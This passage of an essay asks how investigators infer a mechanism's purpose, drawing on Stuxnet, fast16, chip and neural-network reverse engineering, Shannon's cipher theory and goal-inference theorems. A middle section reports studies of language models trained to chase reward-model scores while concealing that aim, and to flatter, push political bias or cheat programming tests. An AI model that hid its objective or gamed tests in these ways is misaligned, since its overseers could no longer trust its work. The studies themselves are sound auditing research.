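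Even if a tool scored well on unfamiliar functions, its score would depend on habits that programmers share. The nine-cell program fits both noughts and crosses and the number game, but a tool would probably label the cells a board, with the same confidence even if somebody had written the program for the number game.

### Stuxnet

In 2010 security researchers had to work out the purpose of Stuxnet, a program whose authors had good reason not to explain it. The security company Symantec had established that Stuxnet was sabotage software that altered the programs on industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. The company couldn't identify the target, so it asked the public for help. An expert in Profibus, a communication standard for factory equipment, sent tips, and in November Symantec announced a breakthrough.

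Stuxnet required the controllers to be connected to frequency converters, which set the speed of electric motors. The converters had to come from at least one of two makers, one in Finland and the other in Tehran. According to Iran Times, there had to be at least 33 of them. The motors also had to be running between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second).

Symantec wrote that it now understood the purpose of all of Stuxnet's code, meaning that it could explain what each part did to the motors. It didn't claim to know what the motors were turning, and said only that a conveyor belt in a packaging plant was unlikely. To go further, it used a fact from outside the code. The United States controls exports of certain converters that run above 600 hertz because they can be used to enrich uranium. Symantec also asked readers to suggest other uses for such converters.

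Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, noted that such converters also drive a kind of vacuum pump common in high-technology industry. They wrote that Symantec's findings alone were "not yet sufficient" to show that Stuxnet was aimed at Iran's enrichment plants, which use fast-spinning centrifuges.

Two other numbers in the code made the case stronger. Stuxnet listed 1,064 hertz as the motor's normal frequency, and the highest frequency in it was 1,410. Neither number means much until we know the size of the rotor. The speed of a rotor's wall depends on its radius $r$ as well as its frequency $f$:

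$$v = 2\pi r f$$

Albright and Stricker's figures for the IR-1, Iran's main centrifuge, imply a radius of about 5 centimetres. At that radius, the rotor wall moves at 334 metres per second at 1,064 hertz and 443 metres per second at 1,410 hertz. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) gives the aluminium rotor's maximum speed as 440 to 450 metres per second. In a wider centrifuge that Iran was developing, the wall would have moved at 642 metres per second at 1,410 hertz, so that frequency matches the limit for the IR-1 but not for the wider design.

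The match with the normal frequency is even better evidence, partly because the investigators learned that frequency before Stuxnet is thought to have reached Iran. A government official told Albright's institute in mid-2008 that it was 1,064 hertz for the IR-1, so nobody could have adjusted the figure to suit the code. An unrelated machine equally likely to run at any whole number of hertz from 807 to 1,210 would have one chance in 404 of matching. Another official gave the figure as 1,065, and allowing a difference of one hertz either way raises the chance to about one in 135. This is a rough estimate, since nobody has surveyed the machines that run at these speeds, but it explains why investigators took the coincidence seriously.

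The frequency identifies a type of centrifuge, not a building. Pakistan supplied the design, so a Pakistani centrifuge of the same type could have matched as well. The further step to Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, relied on evidence of other kinds:

| In the code | Outside knowledge | What the two suggest together |
|---|---|---|
| Converters from makers in Finland and Tehran | Stuxnet was far more common in Iran than elsewhere | A target in Iran |
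| Motors running at 807 to 1,210 hertz | Few industries need such speeds, but enrichment does | Perhaps an enrichment plant |
| A normal frequency of 1,064 hertz and a highest frequency of 1,410 | The IR-1's normal frequency and the strength of its rotor | The IR-1 centrifuge |
| No place name | Natanz replaced about 1,000 IR-1s in late 2009 or early 2010 | The plant at Natanz |

The last row is the weakest. Centrifuges at Natanz often broke, at a rate of up to ten per cent a year. The plant had at most 8,692 installed, so about 870 breakages in a year would have been unremarkable. A thousand within a few months exceeded that rate, but Albright and colleagues acknowledged that bad manufacturing could have been the cause. They also found no confirmation that Natanz had converters from either maker. In February 2011, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Symantec's long report (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien,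 2011), still described the target in general terms as an industrial control system or a set of similar ones.

Identifying the plant didn't settle what Stuxnet was supposed to achieve there. Albright and colleagues observed that Stuxnet failed if the goal was to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if the goal was to break a limited number and delay Iran without anyone noticing the cause. The code and the damage are compatible with both goals. Stuxnet's developers carefully disguised its presence, which favours the second goal, because there would be little point in hiding from operators who had no centrifuges left.

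### fast16

In a second case, analysts had made less progress on the same inference. In *fast16* (April 2026), the security company SentinelOne describes a sabotage program with components from 2005, which altered other programs as a computer read them from its disk. One inserted routine multiplied the values in three arrays (lists of numbers) by scaling factors. The analysts could follow the arithmetic and were confident that it was meant to falsify results. But without knowing which programs the routine was inserted into, they wrote, they couldn't "fully resolve what those arrays represent".

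In this case, a name had survived in the file: the label "fast16", left over from the developers' computer. The same label appeared in a leaked list that American intelligence operators had used to recognise other people's software. The label helped the analysts connect the program with its possible origins but gave them no information about the arrays.

The instructions that fast16 searched for were more useful. It had 101 rules for recognising pieces of code in other programs. SentinelOne ran these rules against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more, all of them tools for precise calculation. The best matches were LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions, and two programs for modelling buildings and water.

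Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed that fast16 targeted the simulation program LS-DYNA and found that it also targeted another, AUTODYN. Once the analysts knew this, they could look up what the numbers in the code stood for. For example, fast16 checked which mathematical model of a material the user had selected. Model 3 is for high explosives in LS-DYNA but for an ideal gas in AUTODYN, so the digit can't be interpreted without the manual for the right program.

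Symantec also found that fast16 interfered only when a simulated material became denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. No ordinary substance is that dense at normal pressure, but uranium, at about 19, can reach that density when an explosion compresses it. Symantec concluded that fast16 was almost certainly meant to disrupt nuclear weapons research. The density alone wouldn't have singled out uranium, because gold and tungsten are about as dense. The conclusion also depends on the explosive models and on knowing why anyone would simulate explosives together with such a dense material. Symantec thanked the same institute that had studied Stuxnet for that knowledge.

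Symantec remained unsure what the people running the simulations were supposed to think. The false results might have persuaded them that a failed design worked or that a working one had failed, or simply made them distrust the software. The authors added rules for an older version of the simulation software after rules for a newer one, a small clue that the users may have noticed something odd and gone back to the version they trusted.

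## How has reverse engineering done where the answer was known?

Fast16's authors have never published their plans, so nobody can check Symantec's reading of it against them. To find out how far we can trust this kind of reasoning, we have to test it on mechanisms that somebody already understands. Researchers have done this with a games-console chip, a robot steered by living neurones, and artificial neural networks of very different sizes. Most of the tests measure whether an investigator can find out what a mechanism computes, or how. Only the tests on language models come close to measuring whether an investigator can find out what a mechanism is for.

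### Breaking a chip one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in the Atari games console. Engineers had already worked out the connections among the 6502's 3,510 transistors from photographs, accurately enough to simulate the chip running old games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor and disable any of them. They already knew how the chip worked and wanted to see whether these methods would reveal it to someone who didn't.

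One of these methods imitates the study of brain damage. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as lost if its first picture never appeared:

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

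The published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but this makes no difference to the argument.

Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to label a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors help to carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program might use. Suppose that one transistor belongs to the carry line of an adder, and that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games tested that needs that carry before it draws its first picture. Disabling the transistor then stops only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop a fourth game that needed the same carry. The designers of the 6502 also can't have intended any part of it for Donkey Kong, because the chip went on sale in 1975 and the game appeared in 1981. The game's instructions are in the cartridge, so even someone who understood the chip perfectly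 would not find the game in it.

Recording the chip's activity was also misleading. Some transistors switched more often when the latest point on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some neurones respond to particular images. Jonas and Kording picked out five of these transistors, which they knew were not directly related to brightness. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But they recognised these patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew.

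The wiring was more informative. An earlier algorithm had sorted the transistors in one region of the chip by their connections alone. One group contained the transistors that store the chip's state, and another contained those that control how three registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. The groups reflected real differences in what the transistors do, although someone who had never heard of a register might not have known what the groups were.

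Jonas and Kording's study is weaker evidence against reading computation from structure than it first appears. They blame the methods, and say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Chip analysts search for such components when they work from a netlist. Jonas and Kording also think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains.

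### What counts as understanding a circuit?

Jonas and Kording judged each method by whether it led towards the description of a processor that engineering students learn. Nobody has such a description of a brain. Gurushankar and Grover (2021) respond to Jonas and Kording in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* with a formal standard that doesn't require such a description. The standard develops the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's suggestion that someone who understands a radio should be able to fix it.

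In their definition, a circuit consists of nodes with one-way connections. Each node stores a symbol and repeatedly replaces it with a new one, which it computes from its own symbol, the symbols it receives and any outside input. An *intervention* changes the function that one node computes at one step. The investigator gets a complete description of the circuit, C, and a list of goals, where each goal $\mathcal{F}_p$ is a set of input-output behaviours that somebody would accept. The investigator must then write a program that takes the number of a goal, $p$, and finds the smallest set of interventions, $Z$, for which

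$$\text{the behaviour of } C \text{ after } Z \text{ is in } \mathcal{F}_p \quad\text{and}\quad |Z|\le L$$

Here $|Z|$ is the number of interventions and $L$ is the maximum allowed. If no such set exists, the program must report this. The program can be at most $M$ bits long and can try at most $Q$ sets of interventions on the circuit before answering.

The limit on length prevents the investigator from storing the answer to every possible request. For example, we could use the removal results for the 6502 to find which transistor to disable if we wanted to stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games running, but only because the results list every transistor. Someone who understood the chip could work out the answer from a much shorter description.

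In one of Gurushankar and Grover's examples, a message travels along the diagonal of a square grid of nodes, from one corner to the opposite one. Each goal is to deliver the message to some other node. To find a path to the node at (5, 2), the program starts there and reduces the larger coordinate until the two are equal, passing through (4, 2) and (3, 2) to the diagonal at (2, 2). The same short rule works for every node, so the length of the program grows only with the number of digits in the node's position.

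Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no algorithm can reverse engineer every circuit in this sense if the nodes can hold infinitely many symbols and the algorithm can't experiment on the circuit. Such an algorithm would find the smallest set of interventions for any goal, and if that set is empty, the circuit already behaves as desired. The algorithm could therefore determine whether any computer program's behaviour belonged to a given set, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible. The proof doesn't apply to the 6502, which has a finite number of states, and it leaves open whether an investigator could understand any particular circuit.

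This definition is a good test of whether someone knows how a circuit works, but it takes the circuit's goals as given. An investigator who satisfied the definition could turn the adder with the stuck carry line into a working adder, or a working adder into an exclusive-or device, without knowing which change was a repair.

### A robot that used a different code

An investigator can also predict a mechanism's behaviour well and still be wrong about how it works. Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009) showed this in *On the Precarious Path of Reverse Neuro-engineering*, using a Lego robot with two ultrasonic "eyes". Signals from each eye stimulated a different place in a network of cortical neurones in a dish. A computer program used the neurones' response to determine which side the nearest obstacle was on, then sent a command to one of the wheels. The robot avoided the walls and obstacles throughout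 the 1,500-second run.

The program used only the order in which certain neurones first fired, ignoring how many times each one fired and the exact intervals between firings. In a simplified version with three neurones, the order A, B, C might mean that the obstacle was on the left, and C, A, B that it was on the right.

Marom and colleagues then imagined a neurophysiologist who could see all this activity and knew which eye had caused it, but didn't know the program's rule. This neurophysiologist suspects that what matters is how many spikes (the brief electrical pulses of neurones) the whole network produces from moment to moment. To test this, the researchers divided roughly the first tenth of a second of each response into five-millisecond intervals and counted the spikes in each. They trained a standard statistical classifier on 80 per cent of the responses and tested it on the rest.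 It identified the correct eye about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

The robot steers by the order in which its neurones fire, though a neurophysiologist would naturally conclude that it steers by the total number of spikes. An investigator who looked only at the neurones would have no reason to prefer the order to the count. The spike counts do carry information about the obstacle, but the program that drives the wheels never uses it. This supports Heemskerk's proposal to limit a state's content to what later parts of the system can recover from it.

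An experiment could have exposed the mistake by swapping the neurones' labels before the recordings reached the robot, without changing the time of any spike. The total count would be the same at every moment, but the order of the neurones would be different, so the robot would probably start making wrong turns. Ehud Ahissar, one of the paper's reviewers, made the more general point that a well-designed experiment can rule out one of two competing theories. Marom and colleagues agreed that this might work for their robot, which has a single design principle, but suggested that evolved systems may not have one. They may be right, but a robot with a known design principle can't provide evidence for that.

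The test concerned how the robot represents an obstacle, not what the representation is for. The imaginary neurophysiologist already knew that the task was to tell left from right. The neurones had no such task until the experimenters connected them to a robot, and the same cells could have controlled a lamp instead.

### How many explanations fit one small network?

A programmer had written the robot's rule, so there was a rule to find. Training adjusts an artificial neural network's connections until its outputs are right, so there may be no such rule to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of *mechanistic interpretability*, the reverse engineering of trained networks, lead to a single explanation.

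They trained a network to compute XOR, the exclusive-or of two inputs. It had two layers of three units between the inputs and the output, so a computer could examine every possible sub-network. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler operations, including these two:

$$(A \text{ or } B)\ \text{and not}\ (A \text{ and } B) \qquad\qquad (A \text{ and not } B)\ \text{or}\ (B \text{ and not } A)$$

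Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies to find which method the network uses by inspecting it. One was to look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right answers when everything else has been removed, and then work out which logic gate each of its units could be. They found 85 such circuits, with 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that carry out its steps. In the first formula above, inputs of 0 and 0 make "A or B" equal to 0, and the output is 0. If we force "A or B" to be 1, as it is for inputs of 1 and 0, the output becomes 1. To test whether certain units carry out this step, researchers run the network on 0 and 0 but give those units the activity they had in a run on 1 and 0. The units pass if this and every other such exchange changes the network's output as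 the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues excluded exchanges of 0 and 1 from their count, so these results don't come from the ambiguity that such exchanges create in a single logic gate. Larger networks had more possible explanations. When the researchers increased each layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. They also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

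These numbers partly reflect how easy the tests are to pass. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself may not be the one that the complete network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation has to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any part out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments. They also consider the view that we don't need a unique explanation if the ones we have let us predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for an engineer, but not for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses.

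All of these explanations describe a network that computes XOR. They differ in how it does so, and none of them covers what the network is for. If training had ended too soon and the network gave 0 for inputs of 1 and 0, we would call this a mistake because we know the researchers were training it to compute XOR.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether investigators can discover a purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a language model, a neural network that produces text, to pursue an objective that its users wouldn't notice. During training, a second program called a reward model often scores a language model's answers, and it can give high scores to worse answers. The hidden objective was to give whatever answers reward models would score highly, even when other answers would be better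 for the user. For example, if reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, the language model would add chocolate. Marks and colleagues also trained it not to reveal the objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three had access to the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

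We can't tell from this comparison how much the structure contributed to the successful teams' results, because the teams with the weights also had the training data, which are a record of the model's history. Only one team lacked this access, so its failure may have had other causes.

The teams had to find the purpose behind the model's behaviour, which was harder than describing it. A team that noticed the chocolate in the model's recipes could conclude that the model liked chocolate, or that the recipes came from a confectioner's website. Only teams that connected the chocolate with the model's other odd habits could see that they all served to get high scores from a reward model. On Nicholas Shea's account, training can give a system a purpose by strengthening whatever produces a certain result, so getting high scores was the model's purpose in one of the senses that philosophers have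 defended. But its makers had a different purpose for it, which was to test investigators.

Sheshadri and colleagues separated behaviour from structure more carefully. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Another language model investigated them. It could always talk to the model under test, and in most runs it had one other tool. None of the tools gave it the training data. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and a separate program checked whether any was right.

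With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a further language model to write many fragments of text and had the model under test continue them, so it relied entirely on behaviour. Five other tools examined or altered the model's internal activity, and their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model:

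| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

More information could make an investigator do worse. One internal tool, meant to make the model more honest, often led it to report faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. In other cases the investigator had good evidence but didn't know how to interpret it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that just reproduced the expected test results. An internal tool detected activity related to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles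 and never discovered the cheating.

Internal tools sometimes helped. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activity down into simpler patterns that people can often name, raised this to 8 by revealing activity related to regulation and criticism of government. Two of the tools that relied on behaviour led to success in 15 runs each.

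These results show that present methods of interpreting these models' internal activity are less useful than a good set of questions. They don't show that behaviour contains more information than structure, since anyone with a model's weights can run it and observe all of its behaviour, and it is harder to recover the weights through conversation alone.

### Traces of training

Some of the behavioural tools worked because the model's replies let the investigator infer part of its training data without having access to it. The tool that asked for continuations of text did best on models that had learned from documents, succeeding in up to 86.6 per cent of runs, probably because these models could reproduce descriptions of their own behaviour from the documents. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. When a tool made this model write the user's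 side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed what its training examples had been like.

Training also leaves traces inside a model, and how easy they are to read depends on the training method. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, with four tools for examining a model's internals, the cause of the behaviour was much easier to find in some models than in others.

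In most tests of this kind, researchers add a quirk to a finished model with a short course of further training. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed the quirk into a model's original training, which is closer to how a model would acquire an unwanted habit by accident. This often made the quirk harder to find, and it was usually harder still when a second model had learned the quirk by imitating the first. Adding a quirk later may leave traces that make it easier to find, so the successes with planted behaviours may exaggerate how well the same tools would find a habit that nobody planted.

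In that study's main tests, the investigators also had information about each model's history, because their tools compared its internal activity with that of the same model before it acquired the quirk. This is a sensible way to look for a planted quirk, but someone who has only the finished mechanism can't do it.

Other recent work supports this caution. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026) points out that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities and make its writing less natural. It finds that a test model's performance on checks for these problems predicts how well an interpretability tool will recover the planted behaviour. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), access to a model's internal activity helped somewhat in detecting lies, with most of the benefit coming from the last internal layer. But it didn't seem to help with examples unlike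 the detectors' training examples, perhaps because the detectors had learned to recognise one particular kind of deception.

*Pando* (2026) tests something closer to finding out what a model computes. It trained 720 models to make decisions by following known rules. Each rule checked up to four facts in turn from a list of ten, and the investigator had to predict the model's decisions. When a model explained its decisions truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any method of looking inside. But a truthful explanation is a kind of documentation, which an engineer with an unlabelled circuit doesn't have.

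Even the internal tools rely on labels that such an engineer would lack. A language model works with numbers, and a table called its vocabulary pairs some of these numbers with words or parts of words. One common tool, the *logit lens*, uses the model's own output stage and this table to turn internal activity into a list of words. If "submarine" keeps appearing in the list, the investigator can guess the topic with little knowledge of how the network works. Without the vocabulary, the same tool would show only that item 31,207, for example, was unusually active. The investigator might still discover that the model produced this item whenever certain others appeared, but could not tell from the weights that it had anything to do with submarines.

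## Does greater complexity narrow the possible purposes?

The best argument for treating structure as strong evidence of purpose relies on a comparison with code-breaking. An investigator without a language model's vocabulary table could still record millions of patterns among its numbered items, and with enough of them, perhaps only one way of matching words to numbers would fit. Similarly, a single gate can be AND or OR, but a circuit of a million gates ought to suit very few tasks.

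Daniel Dennett's "cryptographer's maxim", quoted in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013), holds that anyone who finds one solution to a puzzle has, special circumstances aside, found the only one. An essay on his letters to the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, *on the nature of purpose*, gives his illustration. Composing a crossword with two different solutions takes great care, even though a crossword is small. Producing two equally good translation programs that disagreed about everything people have ever said would be far harder. Dennett accepts that two solutions are possible in principle, so his claim is about what we should expect.

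### How long a message has to be

Claude Shannon worked out how much text a code-breaker needs. In a simple substitution cipher, the sender always replaces each letter with the same substitute. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and picking one takes log<sub>2</sub> 26!, or about 88.4 bits of information.

The code-breaker can eliminate keys because English is redundant. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry about 4.7 bits. English letters carry much less, since some are common and others are predictable, like the *u* after a *q*. If the difference is about 3.2 bits per letter, only one string of *N* letters in 2<sup>3.2*N*</sup> reads as English. A wrong key turns the coded text into something close to a random string, so the number of wrong keys that nevertheless produce English is roughly

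$$2^{88.4}\times 2^{-3.2N}=2^{\,88.4-3.2N}$$

This falls to one when *N* is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 27.6, which is the figure that Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, calculates.

| Letters intercepted | Wrong keys expected to produce English |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 20 | About 22 million |
| 30 | About 1 in 200 |
| 40 | About 1 in 800 billion |

The figures for short texts are higher than the number of different readings, because keys that differ only in letters the text doesn't contain give the same reading. Shannon corrected for this in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* and put the critical length at about 27 letters. He reported that in practice it is usually easy to find several solutions for a text of 20 letters, while a text of 30 nearly always has just one.

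Shannon also used the calculation to judge disputed solutions, such as the ciphers some readers claim to have found in Shakespeare. We can trust a key that makes sense of much more text than the critical length, but we should be very suspicious of one that makes sense of only about that much or less. The same caution applies to interpreting machines, because an interpretation that needs a special assumption about nearly every part of a device explains very little, however well it fits.

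### What the code-breaker already knows

Shannon's code-breaker already knows that the message is in English and that the sender used a substitution cipher. Without knowing the language, the code-breaker could learn only the pattern of repeated letters from the coded text. XQQX could be *noon*, *deed*, *peep*, or any other four letters with the same pattern in any language. Shannon notes that in an artificial language where every letter is equally likely and independent of the others, a substitution cipher never has a unique solution, however much text the code-breaker intercepts. He also says that if we intercepted a message between Martian invaders, our estimates of what they were likely to say would probably be too uncertain to mean anything.

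Even a text in plain letters can have two readings if we don't know which language it is in. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, imagines a man who scribbles "GRAND LEGS--SEIZE OURS!" just before he falls into a coma. In English this is an odd remark. In French it means "large legacy, sixteen bears", and his uncle has just left him sixteen bears.

One of Shannon's examples has the same form as the problem of labelling a gate. He considers a language with only two symbols, 0 and 1, where the only possible keys are to leave them alone or to exchange them. Suppose an engineer records 30 signals on a wire, of which 20 are high and 10 are low. If she knows that 1s are independent and twice as common as 0s, the odds that high stands for 1 are

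$$\frac{(2/3)^{20}(1/3)^{10}}{(1/3)^{20}(2/3)^{10}}=2^{10}=1{,}024\ \text{to}\ 1$$

If 0s and 1s are equally common, the odds are still 50-50 after a million signals. The engineer can get the count from the wire, but has to know from elsewhere how common 1s should be.

When we interpret a machine, our knowledge of the tasks that people or animals need to perform plays the role that knowledge of the language plays in deciphering a text. We can tell that gears in the Antikythera mechanism represent the Moon's motion because we already know how the Moon moves and that people cared about it. This knowledge can be rough, which helps Dennett's argument. Shannon notes that in practice only extreme errors in the starting probabilities matter much, because the number of possibilities changes exponentially with the length of the text. An archaeologist who is wrong by a factor of a hundred about how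 often the Greeks built planetaria can still reach the right conclusion from enough gears. But someone with no idea what the makers wanted is like the person who intercepts the Martians' messages.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell suggested that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what the parts or the relations are. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that this would amount to knowing almost nothing, because any collection of things can have any structure as long as it contains enough of them.

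Suppose we know only that one thing bears some relation to a second, and the second bears it to a third. We can give a spoon, a river and a bus this structure by defining a relation that holds from the spoon to the river, from the river to the bus, and in no other case. The same method works for more complicated structures, with more objects and a longer list of pairs. So if we place no restriction on the relations, we can learn only how many things there are, however complex the structure is. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, saying that he had not really meant that we know nothing but structure.

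The relations an engineer finds in a circuit are causal, so she can't create them just by listing pairs of things. The same condition rules out the claim that a stone runs a program. Newman's objection applies instead to the task, because any circuit trivially has the same structure as some task unless we restrict what counts as one. We routinely do this by considering tasks such as adding, steering or predicting eclipses and ignoring arbitrary relations, such as one between a spoon and a bus. That restriction is reasonable, but it comes from what we know about people and animals.

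### When two tasks have the same structure

Greater complexity doesn't help us tell two genuine tasks apart if they have the same structure. Let *I* be an interpretation under which a mechanism performs task A, and let *h* be a one-to-one matching that carries every state and step of A to a state and step of B. The mechanism then performs B under the interpretation that applies *I* followed by *h*. However many parts we add, each one that helps with A because of A's structure will help equally with B. A program that plays the number game would therefore still fit noughts and crosses if we gave it a memory of past games and a way of predicting its opponent's mistakes.

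After a change of variables, the standard equation for the price of a stock option becomes the equation for heat spreading along a rod. A program that solves this equation could be very complicated, with methods for saving memory and controlling errors, but none of those methods would show whether its purpose was to price options or to model heat.

Shannon's theory allows for such cases. He calls a cipher *ideal* if the code-breaker never reaches a unique solution. For the strongest kind, he proves that enciphering a message with one key and deciphering it with another must always produce an equally probable message. The redundancy of the language then eliminates none of the keys, because each one gives a sensible message. Ciphers for natural languages rarely come close to this, which favours Dennett. But exchanging 0 and 1 throughout a circuit, or reflecting a noughts and crosses board,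 meets the condition automatically, so a symmetrical mechanism has two readings without anyone having to contrive them, as the composer of a crossword with two solutions must.

Fixed sensors and effectors can break the symmetry, much as a *crib*, a stretch of coded text whose meaning is already known, helps a code-breaker. There are eight ways to match the noughts and crosses program's cells to squares on the board. If cell 2 receives its signal from a pressure pad in the top left corner, only two remain. If cell 7 also receives its signal from the next pad in the top row, only one remains, and the engineer knows what the other seven cells stand for without examining their pads.

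A sensor can narrow a device's possible purposes because its physical make-up limits what it responds to. A photocell responds to light and hardly at all to sound, so an engineer who doesn't know who built the device can still rule out a purpose that requires detecting sound. But sensors don't distinguish between things that affect them in the same way, which is why Dennett's coin detector could serve a different purpose in Panama.

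### Dividing behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Someone who knows what every sensor and motor does can predict a machine's behaviour in every situation and still be unsure of its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a theorem about this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether a computer could learn what people want by watching them, given that people often make mistakes.

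They divide an agent into two parts. A *reward function*, *R*, gives a score to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. A *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a *policy*, π, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. The planner includes all the agent's skill and all its biases. A pair fits the observed behaviour if

$$p(R)=\pi$$

The theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the given policy. Further observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. The observer is like a code-breaker facing one of Shannon's perfectly secret ciphers, in which any message could have produced any coded text under some key.

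A code-breaker could still make progress if some keys were more likely than others, so the obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. The second part of the argument is that this doesn't work. Consider a robot at a junction, with a charger to the left and a pit to the right. It always turns left, and two accounts of it fit equally well:

| Account of the robot | Score for the charger | Score for the pit | Rule for choosing | Result |
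|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to charge and is competent | 1 | −1 | Take the highest score | Left |
| It wants to fall into the pit and gets everything backwards | −1 | 1 | Take the lowest score | Left |

The second account adds only two minus signs, one in the reward function and one in the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward function and planner together, so the two accounts are almost equally simple. The same change works for an agent of any complexity. But a helper who believed the second account would push the robot into the pit, so it matters which account is right.

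Some absurd accounts may even be simpler than the sensible one. We could say that the agent wants nothing and simply follows π, or that it wants only to do whatever π specifies. Both require little more than a description of the behaviour, which any account has to include. A sensible account of a person needs extra detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the sensible account more complex than the absurd ones, but they present this as a conjecture. They also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because somebody could invent one in which the sensible account is the shortest.

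Including a program's running time in the measure of simplicity makes little difference. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the simplest absurd accounts, but still allow mixtures of them. It also wouldn't exclude the backwards robot, since adding a minus sign to both the goal and the planner barely changes their complexity.

A better reply is to assume that agents usually do what serves their goals, which excludes the backwards robot. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some such assumption is necessary and call it *normative*, because observation alone can't establish it. They describe one later attempt to use it as promising. In that attempt, a program first assumes that a person is nearly rational, then adjusts its model to fit the person's regular mistakes. Dennett openly relies on the same assumption for people, animals and artefacts.

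The assumption is well supported for artefacts, because few people build robots that pursue the opposite of what their builders want. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that behaviour determines a goal, but it does much less to undermine the claim that behaviour is evidence of a goal. That evidence depends on knowing something about how people build robots.

### Looking inside the agent

The theorem concerns behaviour, and two agents that behave alike can work differently. An engineer who opened the robot might find one part that predicts the result of each turn, another that scores that result, and a third that compares the scores. She could then reject the explanation that the robot wants nothing and simply follows a list of instructions. To this extent, structure is better evidence than behaviour.

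Armstrong and Mindermann test the idea with a poker player called Alice, who has a strong hand against Bob. Bob can beat her only with four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which settles the hand, rather than folding. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same action.

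Armstrong and Mindermann warn that we can rely on her algorithm to settle the question only if its variables mean what their names suggest. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is more than a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is less than a half.

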